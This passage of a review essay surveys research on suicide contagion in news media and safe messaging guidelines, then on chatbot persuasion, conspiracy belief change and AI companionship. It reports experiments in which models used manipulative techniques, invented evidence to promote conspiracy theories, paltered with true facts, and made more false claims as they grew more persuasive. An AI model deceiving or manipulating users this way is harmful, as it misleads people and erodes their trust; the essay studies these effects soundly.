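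Later work has looked more closely at the meaning journalists give to a death. *Is the narrative the message?* (Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, 2023) compared the narratives in suicide reports with changes in the number of suicides and found that some narratives preceded fewer deaths.

Randomised trials provide better evidence about cause, because participants are assigned stories at random. *Association of Logic's hip hop song "1-800-273-8255" with Lifeline calls and suicides* (Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues, 2021) summarises the trials of stories about hope and recovery. Some found that the stories reduced suicidal thoughts, particularly among people with risk factors for suicidal behaviour, and there was some evidence that the stories made people more willing to seek help. However, a change in thoughts or intentions does not necessarily change behaviour.

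The same story can also affect people differently, and an average across all viewers would hide much of the difference. *Determining the effects of films with suicidal content* (2015), a laboratory experiment, found that less vulnerable viewers had stronger emotional reactions to a film that ended in a suicide. Among more vulnerable viewers, suicidal tendencies rose, particularly if they identified with the character who died. Films in which someone overcame a crisis may have helped this group.

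A 2021 study by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues measured calls to a crisis line and suicides when a song about the line was receiving wide attention. In April 2017 the American rapper Logic released a song whose title is the telephone number of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, now the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The song is about a caller who no longer wants to live, and in the video his recovery starts with the call. The researchers used Twitter posts to identify the 34 days when the song received most attention, after its release and after Logic's performances at two awards ceremonies. The Lifeline received 9,915 more calls than expected over those days, a rise of 6.9% (4.6% to 9.2%). There were 245 fewer suicides than expected (36 to 453), a fall of 5.5% (0.8% to 10.1%).

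The evidence that calls rose is much stronger than the evidence that suicides fell. None of the three events alone was followed by a statistically significant fall in suicides. The combined fall was significant in the researchers' preplanned analysis, but not when they added two smaller bursts of attention. A rise in calls can also be a bad sign, since previous peaks had nearly always followed harmful events such as celebrity suicides. After the song, however, calls rose without a rise in deaths.

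The song told a very large audience a story in which somebody called the Lifeline and got better. The number had already been public for years and could be found in seconds, so an assessor who compared only the available facts would have predicted no extra calls.

### Facts about methods

Practical facts also seem to matter, at least for which method people use. In 1991 a best-selling American book recommended particular methods to people with terminal illnesses. Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993) counted suicides in New York City in the year after it came out. Deaths by a method the book recommended rose substantially, but deaths by other methods and the overall suicide rate did not change significantly. Researchers writing in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* (1994) found a similar pattern across the United States. Deaths by one recommended method rose 30.8%, from 334 in 1990 to 437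 in 1991, and deaths by another rose 5.4%.

The New York result suggests substitution, meaning that the book changed the method some people used without changing the total number of suicides. If so, it caused few additional deaths. This would support the conclusion of the availability argument but not the usual reason for it, because people did act on the information in the book.

But an unchanged overall rate is weak evidence of substitution. In a country with 30,000 suicides a year, 103 extra deaths would raise the total by about 0.3%, and normal variation from year to year could easily hide an increase that small. Some of the people who changed method might also have survived an attempt by a different one.

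Publicity can affect the use of a method even when people already know about it. The 2020 meta-analysis excluded studies of newly emerging methods that had accounted for less than 5% of suicides beforehand, so the 30% rise after celebrity deaths concerned established methods, which most readers must have heard of. The researchers pointed to cognitive availability, or how readily something comes to mind. Anyone can borrow a library book, but few people will think of its contents on a particular evening, whereas a front-page story reaches millions at once, including some who are in a crisis that day.

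Repeated coverage is also useful evidence, because the tenth report of a death seldom adds many facts to the first nine. In the Austrian newspaper study, each additional report about the same event was associated with a rise of 0.01 suicides per 100,000 people (0.003 to 0.02). Newspapers repeatedly cover the deaths that interest readers most, so the person's fame may explain part of the association. Still, an editor cannot assume that another article is harmless just because every rival has already printed the details.

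Facts may matter more when a method is new. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) cited several cases, some involving unfamiliar methods, in which detailed coverage led to more deaths by the same method. Few people would already have known the information when the method was unfamiliar, so the availability argument is weak in those cases even for the facts.

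### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

On 31 March 2017 Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama series about a schoolgirl's suicide and the classmates she blamed for it. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues analysed monthly US suicide rates and concluded that suicides among 10- to 17-year-olds rose after the release. The rise appeared only among boys, and the extra deaths continued for the rest of the year.

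Romer doubted this for two reasons. The main character was a girl, so he expected a stronger effect on girls. Suicide among young people was also increasing before the series appeared. Among young men aged 15 to 19, the rate rose 20% from 2016 to 2017, which he thought was too much to blame on one programme.

Romer removed the long-term trend from the data and, like Bridge's team, found a rise among boys in April. But boys' suicides had risen by about as much in March, before almost anyone could have watched the series. He found no significant rise for the three months after the release combined. Girls' suicides rose slightly in April without a similar rise in March, though this could have been chance.

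Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that their models accounted for the long-term trend and the seasons, whereas Romer's ignored the seasons. They explained each of the patterns that troubled him by pointing out that Netflix had shown trailers to young people throughout March and that the series included a suicide attempt by a boy.

Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"*, answered that contagion researchers would not expect a trailer to have as large an effect as the series itself. Twitter discussion of the series increased in April, and Google searches about suicide did not rise noticeably before 6 April. He added that Bridge's team had predicted a stronger effect on girls. The team's forecasting method also assumed linear trends, but suicides among boys were rising at an increasing rate.

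Bridge and colleagues also pointed to another study that found a rise among people aged 10 to 19. That study is only partly independent evidence, because both teams analysed national deaths in the same months, and anything else that affected young people that spring would have influenced both results. According to Romer, the other study also found a clear rise among young males in March but not in its test for April alone.

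Romer has the better argument about timing. A rise that starts before the release is poor evidence that the release caused it, and Bridge's team did not show that the trailers had a large enough effect to explain March. Even so, Romer thought the series had probably done vulnerable girls more harm than good. He suggested weekly data as a better test. The researchers who studied Logic's song had daily figures for the whole country, so such a test may be possible, though the numbers for one age group would be small on some days.

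Harm and benefit may also cancel out in national figures. Romer described a survey about the second season in which some vulnerable viewers who watched every episode were less suicidal afterwards than people who had not watched. Those who stopped partway did worse, but some may have stopped because they already felt worse. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* (2023), a review of 27 studies of the series, also found evidence of both harm and benefit, and could not rule out publication bias.

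### The evidence behind safe messaging guidelines

Safe messaging guidelines are public-health advice on how to speak or write about suicide without raising risk. The World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention published their latest version for the media in 2023. They advise journalists not to describe the method or location, romanticise the death, present suicide as a solution or reduce it to a single cause. They also advise journalists to tell readers where to find help and to report how people have coped with suicidal thoughts.

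Scotti Requena and colleagues combined 15 studies from 11 countries that compared the periods before and after such guidelines came out. Articles published afterwards were 33% more likely to leave out the method (15% to 53%) and 56% more likely to include accurate information about suicide and its prevention (30% to 88%). The effect on deaths is unclear. Only three studies measured it, and their combined rate ratio was 0.97 (0.84 to 1.11), compatible with a 16% fall in suicides or an 11% rise.

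The largest fall occurred in Austria, which introduced guidelines in 1987. Newspapers in Vienna and other regions cooperated to different degrees, and the effect was clearest where cooperation was strong. This makes it more plausible that the newspapers' behaviour was responsible. But the study covered 17 years before the guidelines and 18 years after, enough time for many other influences on suicide to change. Two studies in Canada had less encouraging results, and some journalists there had opposed the guidelines.

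The case for the guidelines therefore depends mostly on evidence that certain kinds of coverage are followed by more deaths, with much less evidence that adopting the guidelines prevents deaths. Several of the studies also share researchers. Niederkrotenthaler worked on the Austrian newspaper study, the 2020 meta-analysis, the study of Logic's song and the guideline review, in which he and his co-authors assessed some of their own earlier work. More replications by independent teams would help. In the meantime, newsrooms lose little by following the guidelines, since a news report seldom needs to include the method to inform its readers.

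### From mass media to private conversations

Some of the mechanisms behind media contagion could also operate in a conversation with a chatbot. The clearest example is normalisation, which falls under the encouragement channel. An article can make suicide seem like a reasonable response to debt or grief, and so can a chatbot's reply. The reply may be more persuasive because it concerns the user's own situation.

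The benefit of hopeful stories should also carry over to chatbots. The trials of recovery stories are closer to a chatbot conversation than the population studies are, because they measured a story's effect on individual people. A chatbot can tell such a story, or help a user remember how she got through an earlier crisis.

Identification is less certain to apply to chatbots. Readers of suicide reports identify with the person who died, often a famous person they have admired for years. A chatbot has no death of its own for the user to imitate. But it can talk about a person who died or play a character the user likes, and viewers in the film experiment responded to fictional characters.

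The percentages from the media studies cannot be applied directly to chatbot conversations. The 13% rise in suicides after celebrity deaths is an average for whole populations, in which most people were not at risk and many had not seen the story. A person who tells a chatbot that she wants to die is at much higher risk than the average newspaper reader. The chatbot's reply might therefore do her far more harm, or far more good, than an article does the average reader.

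A celebrity's death is discussed across the country, which may be part of why it affects so many people, whereas a chatbot's reply in a private conversation reaches one person. But a model that tends to give harmful replies can do so in a great many conversations on different days, so researchers would have no single event after which to look for a rise in deaths. The release of a new model would provide a date, but users would adopt it gradually and other things would change in the meantime.

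Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can also respond to its user, for example by agreeing with her hopeless view of her life every night for months. The media studies did not measure anything like this. The closest comparison is repeated coverage of one death, but those articles did not change in response to what a reader said.

The guidelines need adapting for the same reason. Chatbots can follow the advice to leave out methods, avoid presenting suicide as a solution and tell people where to find help. The advice about headlines and front pages has no direct equivalent for chatbots. The guidelines also don't cover how to answer someone who says she has already called a helpline and it did not help.

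Adding a helpline number may not be enough to make a harmful reply safe. Suicides did not fall after the Austrian articles that gave contact details for a support service. Logic's song presented the number in a story about someone who called and recovered. A chatbot that agrees that a user's situation is hopeless and then gives her a helpline number is closer to the articles than to the song.

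## Experiments on AI persuasion

The availability argument rests on an unstated premise that a reply can do harm only through its facts. A same-facts comparison tests this premise by giving groups of people the same information in different ways. If the premise held for persuasion, people would change their minds equally whether they read the facts on a page or got them from a chatbot.

Few experiments keep the facts strictly the same across conditions, and the one that comes closest had only 43 participants. Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, chose five arguments for recycling and five for public transport, each with a supporting fact. They gave each participant one of the two topics as an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game, and their software tracked whether all five facts had come up. Afterwards, 79% of the chat group said the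 topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of the essay group. But 29% of each group said they were now more inclined to act.

This is weak evidence because each group had only about 14 people. Most participants already recycled or used public transport often, which left little room for their intentions to rise. The chatbot could also answer questions, so even here the two groups did not see identical content.

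Larger studies compare a chatbot with a text that argues for the same side, but do not match every fact between the two. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a choice about a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. About a third received a set of cards that favoured one side, and the rest chatted with the model, which had secret instructions to argue for one side.

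On investments, the chatbot changed more minds than the cards did, and more people staked bonus money on the strategy they ended up with. On public policy, it also changed more minds, and more people agreed to sign a petition, but donations did not rise significantly. On supplements, it had no significant effect on what people did, and one version of the chatbot strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. The supplement cards looked like reviews from ordinary users and were unusually persuasive, which may explain part of this result.

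Akbulut and colleagues also counted eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. When they told the model to use these techniques, 30.3% of its replies on public policy contained at least one. When they gave it only a goal and told it not to deceive anyone, the share was 8.8%. Yet the model usually changed about as many minds under either set of instructions, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. Process harm, as El-Sayed and colleagues define it, can therefore more than triple with little change in the outcome.

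Other studies found no advantage for conversation. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025), a randomised trial, found that a chatbot did no better than ordinary public-health materials at increasing parents' intention to vaccinate their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Parents in the two groups were also about equally likely to want more information afterwards (odds ratio 1.02, 95% interval 0.58 to 1.80). *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) likewise found that static messages and live exchanges shifted opinions by similar amounts. People became more confident in their opinions in every condition except the static message from a bot.

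These results support the availability argument when the alternative is a good text that the person reads. In the experiments, the researchers gave the text to everyone in the comparison group, but outside a study many parents would never have opened the leaflet.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest of these experiments, which compared many ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. In it, 19 language models argued with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked with a model for nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

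Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message by one of the same models. OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) further in conversation than in writing, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52%) further. The written messages were therefore roughly two-thirds as persuasive as the conversations. The comparison did not hold the facts constant, because a nine-minute conversation has room for more of them than a 200-word message.

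The next table shows how much further opinions moved when the researchers changed the model or its instructions.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.50 |
| Selecting replies with a reward model (open models only) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
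| Giving the model personal data about the user | 0.43 |

Post-training is the further training that turns a model trained on a large amount of text into a useful assistant. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the 3.50-point gap between them came from OpenAI's post-training. That gap was larger than the 3.19-point gain expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The reward model was a second model that predicted how far each possible reply would shift the user's opinion. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This made a small open model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, but it made commercial models only 0.63 points more persuasive on average. Training models to imitate earlier successful conversations made no significant difference.

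The researchers also randomly assigned the models different persuasion strategies. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as they could. Appealing to the user's moral values, or drawing out the user's views before arguing, did worse than that simple instruction.

Strategies that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion across all conditions, and for 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

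The number of claims probably does not explain all of the persuasive effect that conversation adds, so the exchange itself may also contribute. If each claim adds 0.30 points, GPT-4o would need about ten extra claims to produce its advantage over its own written message, but the average conversation in the study contained only 5.6. This calculation is rough because the 0.30 figure comes from comparing strategies.

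The models were less accurate when they gave more facts. Of the 466,769 claims the researchers checked, 81% were accurate. When they told the newer GPT-4o to argue with information, its accuracy fell to 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model and method moved opinions by 15.9 points and made 22.1 claims per conversation. Of those claims, 29.7% were inaccurate, or six or seven per conversation.

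The false claims do not seem to have been more persuasive than the true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make facts up, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade more people. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The false claims probably appear because a model that has to keep producing evidence runs out of good evidence.

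A later contest between AI models and people also suggested that the amount of information matters to persuasion. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did. A chatbot's marginal effect on opinion therefore depends a good deal on who the user would otherwise have talked to.

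The researchers then limited a model to messages as short and slow as the debaters' own. It made 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against the AI. These limits may also have changed how people felt about the conversation, but participants' ratings of argument strength and learning fell much more than their ratings of how well the model understood them.

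In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations changed people's preferences between candidates more than video advertisements typically do. According to Nature Asia (2025), facts and evidence, such as those about policy, persuaded people more than discussion of the candidates' personal qualities. The models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Two commentators quoted by Nature Asia noted that such errors occurred even when the researchers had told the models to be truthful.

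### Personal data and answers to objections

The small effect of personal data in the British experiments appears to conflict with an earlier result. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4 live online. Some opponents received basic demographic information about the participant. When GPT-4 had this information, participants had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than those who debated another person. For example, if 40% moved after debating a person, about 55% would move after debating GPT-4 with this information.

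This figure doesn't isolate the effect of personal data, because the two groups also differed in whether the opponent was a machine, and GPT-4 might have outperformed people even without the data. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models that had personal data with similar models that did not. They used several methods and far more people, and the effect never exceeded one point.

Personal data may also matter more when a model has no other way to learn about someone. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages fitted to the reader's psychological profile were more persuasive than generic ones. The writer of a single message has only the profile to work from, but in a conversation the user supplies better information. Suppose a model is arguing for a new bypass, and its profile of the user lists her age as 45 and says she has a degree. If she replies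 that she is worried about traffic noise at her daughter's school, the model can address that worry with or without the profile.

The British result therefore applies to collecting data about people in advance. It does not show that tailored framing in general has little effect, because even the models without personal data could adapt to what each user wrote. To measure the effect of this adaptation, researchers could let one group talk to a chatbot and give each person in a second group the transcript of someone else's conversation. Both groups would see the same facts, but only the first group would get answers to their own objections.

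### Weakening and strengthening conspiracy beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) explains that many psychologists thought believers would ignore evidence against conspiracy theories because the theories met psychological needs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier corrections had not been convincing or specific enough. They had 2,190 believers discuss a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave evidence against each person's version of the theory.

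Belief in the conspiracy theories discussed fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to the abstract that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published with their data, belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell. In the earlier formula, such conversations have a negative Δ because they leave people better informed.

Follow-up experiments changed one part of the conversation at a time. *Just the facts* tested eight versions on 1,297 people. The AI still reduced belief in conspiracy theories when the researchers told participants that it wanted to change their minds, when they asked participants to debate it, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without any evidence against the theory. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with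 955 people, found that the conversations also worked when participants thought the AI was human.

These experiments suggest that the AI needed evidence to persuade people but did not need a persuasive manner. But the successful versions also responded to the reasons each person gave. *Just the facts* attributes the effect to factual counterarguments aimed at those reasons, so the facts were themselves tailored to each person.

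After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, some Democrats thought he had staged it and some Republicans suspected an inside job. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) had people with such views discuss them with a language model for five turns, while others read a fact sheet about the attempt or discussed an unrelated topic with a model. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports that belief was 0.38 standard deviations lower in the first group, whose average member believed less strongly than about 65% of the others. This figure combines both comparison groups, so it does not show how much the conversations lowered belief compared with the fact sheet alone.

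A model can also use the same methods to promote conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. The table below shows the average change in belief, measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
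|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In most cases the models could mislead people about as well as they could correct them. Participants rated GPT-4o's arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than its arguments against them. The last three models in the table were explicitly allowed to invent evidence, so their figures show what they could do for someone who wanted to deceive, but are weak evidence of how they behave with ordinary users. GPT-5.2 had the same permission but usually argued against the theory, and belief in it fell by 14 points.

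Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its misleading effect by about two-thirds. Sometimes the model listed accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was meant to support. But when it followed its instructions, its effect was still 64% as large as the standard version's. Costello and colleagues call using true statements to mislead "paltering". For example, a model could mention that a government once ran secret experiments and leave out everything that makes the user's theory implausible.

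After the misleading conversations, a second conversation rebutting the false claims brought belief below where it had started. People were also much less willing to spread what they had come to believe. When participants wrote a social media post as an exercise, conversations against a theory changed what they said they would share far more than conversations in favour of it. Still, nobody corrects most private conversations, and a person can act on a belief without posting about it.

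### How public facts can have a marginal effect

These findings support the availability argument in one respect and weaken it in another. If people are persuaded mostly by facts, the hidden premise is closer to the truth for political opinions than one might have expected. But the findings also cast doubt on the assumption that a person who could have found the facts elsewhere would have done so. In the contest with the debaters, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and the AI made about 37 checkable claims. Even if all of these claims could be found in a library, hardly anyone would have collected the same set that afternoon.

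Selection is part of the reason. Suppose there are 100 well-known facts about a vaccine, of which 90 support taking it and 10 are reasons for caution. A person who reads widely will meet mostly supporting facts. If a chatbot presents only the other ten, she may reach the wrong conclusion even though each fact is true and publicly known. The share of people who would have met an equivalent elsewhere, *s*, therefore has to refer to the whole selection. It can be close to 0 for the selection even when it is close to 1 for each fact.

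Answers to objections are even harder to find elsewhere. A leaflet can answer common doubts, but a reader with an unusual one has to look for the answer herself and may give up. A chatbot answers her at once, in the words she used. This can remove sensible doubts about a dangerous plan as well as foolish doubts about a vaccine.

The availability argument does not apply to facts that a model invents, because nobody could have found them in a library, although similar claims might appear on a conspiracy forum. Users also seem poor at noticing invented facts. In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

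Ordinary political campaigning can also mislead voters. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much of it is selective, so AI persuasion could leave voters better informed if it is more accurate than the messages it replaces.

### From opinions to actions

Most of the harms in question are actions, and a change of opinion does not reliably predict action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After talking with AI models, 14,779 British adults were given the chance to sign with their own name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

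Across the models and strategies, the researchers found no significant correlation between how much a version changed opinions and how much it increased signing. In the second experiment, making factual arguments about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support for the petition but the worst of eight for getting people to sign it. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would act and 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

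The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, but produced signatures mainly among people who already did. Measuring only changes of opinion would miss much of the effect on existing supporters. Encouragement may similarly lead someone who is already inclined to do something dangerous, but is hesitating, to act without any change of opinion, though signing a petition is a long way from harming oneself.

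The experiment does not prove that facts are unimportant for action. Even the weakest strategy had a large effect, though it did not use facts alone. Every model was instructed to get the person to sign, so none of the eight groups received the facts without the request. A version that only gave information would have been closer to a same-facts comparison and would have helped to separate facts from encouragement.

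Facts about the act itself worked well in the last experiment of the 2026 contest, where Claude Opus 4.6 competed with professional fundraisers to raise money for Save the Children. The model mainly explained what a donation would achieve. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and those who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of it than those who had talked to a fundraiser. They also rated the AI higher for helping them plan and commit themselves, so encouragement may have contributed here as well.

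### Effects outside paid studies

Researchers paid nearly all these participants to have the conversations, and political campaigns cannot count on such attention. Participants in the 2025 British study averaged seven exchanges, even though they could have stopped after two and still been paid. However, they had already chosen to take part in a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would willingly have long political arguments with an AI, and they add in their 2026 paper that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness.

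This limit is weaker for people who open a chatbot themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a divorce has already given it her attention, and she may write for an hour. Estimates of how far AI could sway an election may therefore be too high, while the same experiments may understate how much a chatbot can influence a user who came looking for guidance.

Most of the effects also fade. In the 2025 British study, 36% to 42% of the shift in opinion remained after a month. About a third of the effect on voters lasted more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the 2026 contest after five to ten months, the effect of the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The conversations about Save the Children no longer had a detectable effect on donations after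 four and a half months.

The fading of a persuasive effect limits some harms more than others. A voter who drifts back to her old opinion before election day will vote as she would have anyway. But a person who acts on the evening of the conversation isn't protected by an effect that would have faded by the following month. Repeated conversations might also renew the effect before it fades, but these experiments did not test that.

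People may resist more when they know what a chatbot is for. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) framed its chatbot as outreach from a campaign and found that disclosing the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive. Disclosure does not always remove the persuasive effect, since the voters in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as did some of the people in *Just the facts*. In the petition experiments, by contrast, the models had instructions to hide their purpose. A user who asks a general-purpose chatbot for help does not expect a campaign, so she may be less guarded than the voters.

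For ethical reasons, none of these researchers could test whether a chatbot can talk someone into serious harm. They measured mild behaviour, such as signing petitions, giving away small sums or investing a bonus. Akbulut and colleagues did not study mental health, companionship or romance. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that everyone in the contest with human experts was talking to a stranger, whereas people often take advice from someone they have known for months.

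## Experiments on companionship and flattery

Someone who has talked to the same chatbot every evening for months may act on a remark that she would ignore from a stranger, even if it tells her nothing new. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister. She already knows what happened, but if the chatbot assures her that she was right, she may decide not to ring her sister. If the conversations comfort her, she may come to feel uneasy without them, and they take up an hour each evening that she doesn't spend with friends, who might have told her to ring. She may also trust the chatbot more than she should when it later gives an opinion about her marriage or her medication.

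These effects can strengthen one another. According to *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people disclose more to a companion that seems not to judge them and replies with approval, and the disclosure deepens the relationship and their reliance on the companion. Friendships between people grow in much the same way, so the cycle counts as relational harm only if it leaves someone worse off than the baseline. Depending on the experiment, the baseline was another person, a video, a less friendly chatbot or nothing.

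### Relief from loneliness

Companion chatbots can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) compared talking to an AI companion for 15 minutes with several other ways of spending the time. They measured loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. One group talked to the AI believing it was a person.

| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | People |
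|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 | 54 |
| Chatting with an AI that posed as a person | 42.7 | 32.8 | 32 |
| Chatting with another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 | 46 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | 37 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | 58 |

Loneliness fell by 6.8 points in the group that knowingly talked to an AI. Compared with the changes in the other groups, the marginal benefit was about 12 points over doing nothing, 4 over YouTube and none over talking to another person. People in the "doing nothing" group sat for 15 minutes without any device, person or pet, which is lonelier than a typical evening at home. The other person was a stranger doing the same paid task, so the result does not show that an AI companion can replace a friend.

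The groups were small, partly because about half of the 601 recruits failed comprehension checks and the researchers excluded them. Most of those excluded had misunderstood a single question, and the results were similar when the researchers included them.

In a longer experiment, 314 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during each conversation, and on four of the seven days it was significantly lower afterwards than in the comparison group. But most of the relief seems to have worn off by the next session. If each day's fall had lasted, loneliness would have dropped by about 40 points over the week. Instead it declined only gradually, and it also declined in the comparison group.

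De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the companion's manner mattered. They gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same model: a caring companion, a formal assistant that showed no emotion, or a limited assistant that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the formal assistant, and did not change significantly with the limited one. The companion's advantage came mostly from making people feel heard and understood.

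A friendlier manner reduced loneliness by an extra 6.6 points, although the underlying model had the same knowledge. This is evidence against the availability argument's unstated assumption that a reply can affect someone only through its facts. Because the effect was beneficial, it is also a reason not to make every chatbot cold for the sake of safety. Adding a comparison group who wrote in a diary would show how much of the relief comes from putting feelings into words and how much from getting a reply.

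### Four weeks with ChatGPT

A week is too short to reveal much about dependence or the loss of friends. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and assigned each to one of nine combinations of format and topic. The format was text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. The topic was anything the participant liked, a set personal topic or a set impersonal one.

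The assigned condition affected how long people talked each day, with averages of 4.4 minutes for the text version, 5.6 for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the expressive voice. The other effects were small. After adjusting for time spent, people with the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on emotional dependence (on a scale from 1 to 5) and 0.03 points lower on loneliness (from 1 to 4). People assigned personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent.

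Even these differences may not be due to the assigned condition alone, because the condition also affected how much time people spent. Six minutes a day was about average for the expressive voice, but someone who used the text version that long was keener than most text users. Comparing people who spent equal time therefore compares somewhat different kinds of people.

More worryingly, heavy users ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and socialised less with other people. Fang and colleagues adjusted for differences at the start, but they did not assign anyone to use the chatbot heavily. Someone whose partner left her in the second week might have become lonelier and turned to ChatGPT for comfort. Her results would look the same if the chatbot had made her lonelier. The same problem affects the finding that the advantages of voice disappeared among people who used it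 most.

Across all conditions, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year might explain both changes, since everyone in the trial used a chatbot. For the same reason, the trial is evidence about the effect of using one version of ChatGPT rather than another, not about whether people would have been better off without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues also first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any attachment that formed in the first few days.

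### Chatbots that behave like friends

The voices in the ChatGPT trial differed in several ways at once. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) instead varied how strongly a chatbot behaved like a friend. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its replies in a chosen direction. Adding more of this vector made the model joke, claim feelings and experiences, and show personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant.

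Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a model with one of five settings, from very cold to very warm. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about their own lives or about British politics. The next table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones.

| Outcome | Difference with a warm model |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 points out of 100 |
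| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Reliance on the AI, including acting on its advice | +2.7 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The warm models made people more attached without measurably improving or damaging their health. This need not conflict with the earlier findings on loneliness, because De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness within minutes of a conversation. Kirk and colleagues also found that warm models improved people's mood straight after talking, but that benefit shrank over the month and did not appear in the final health questionnaires.

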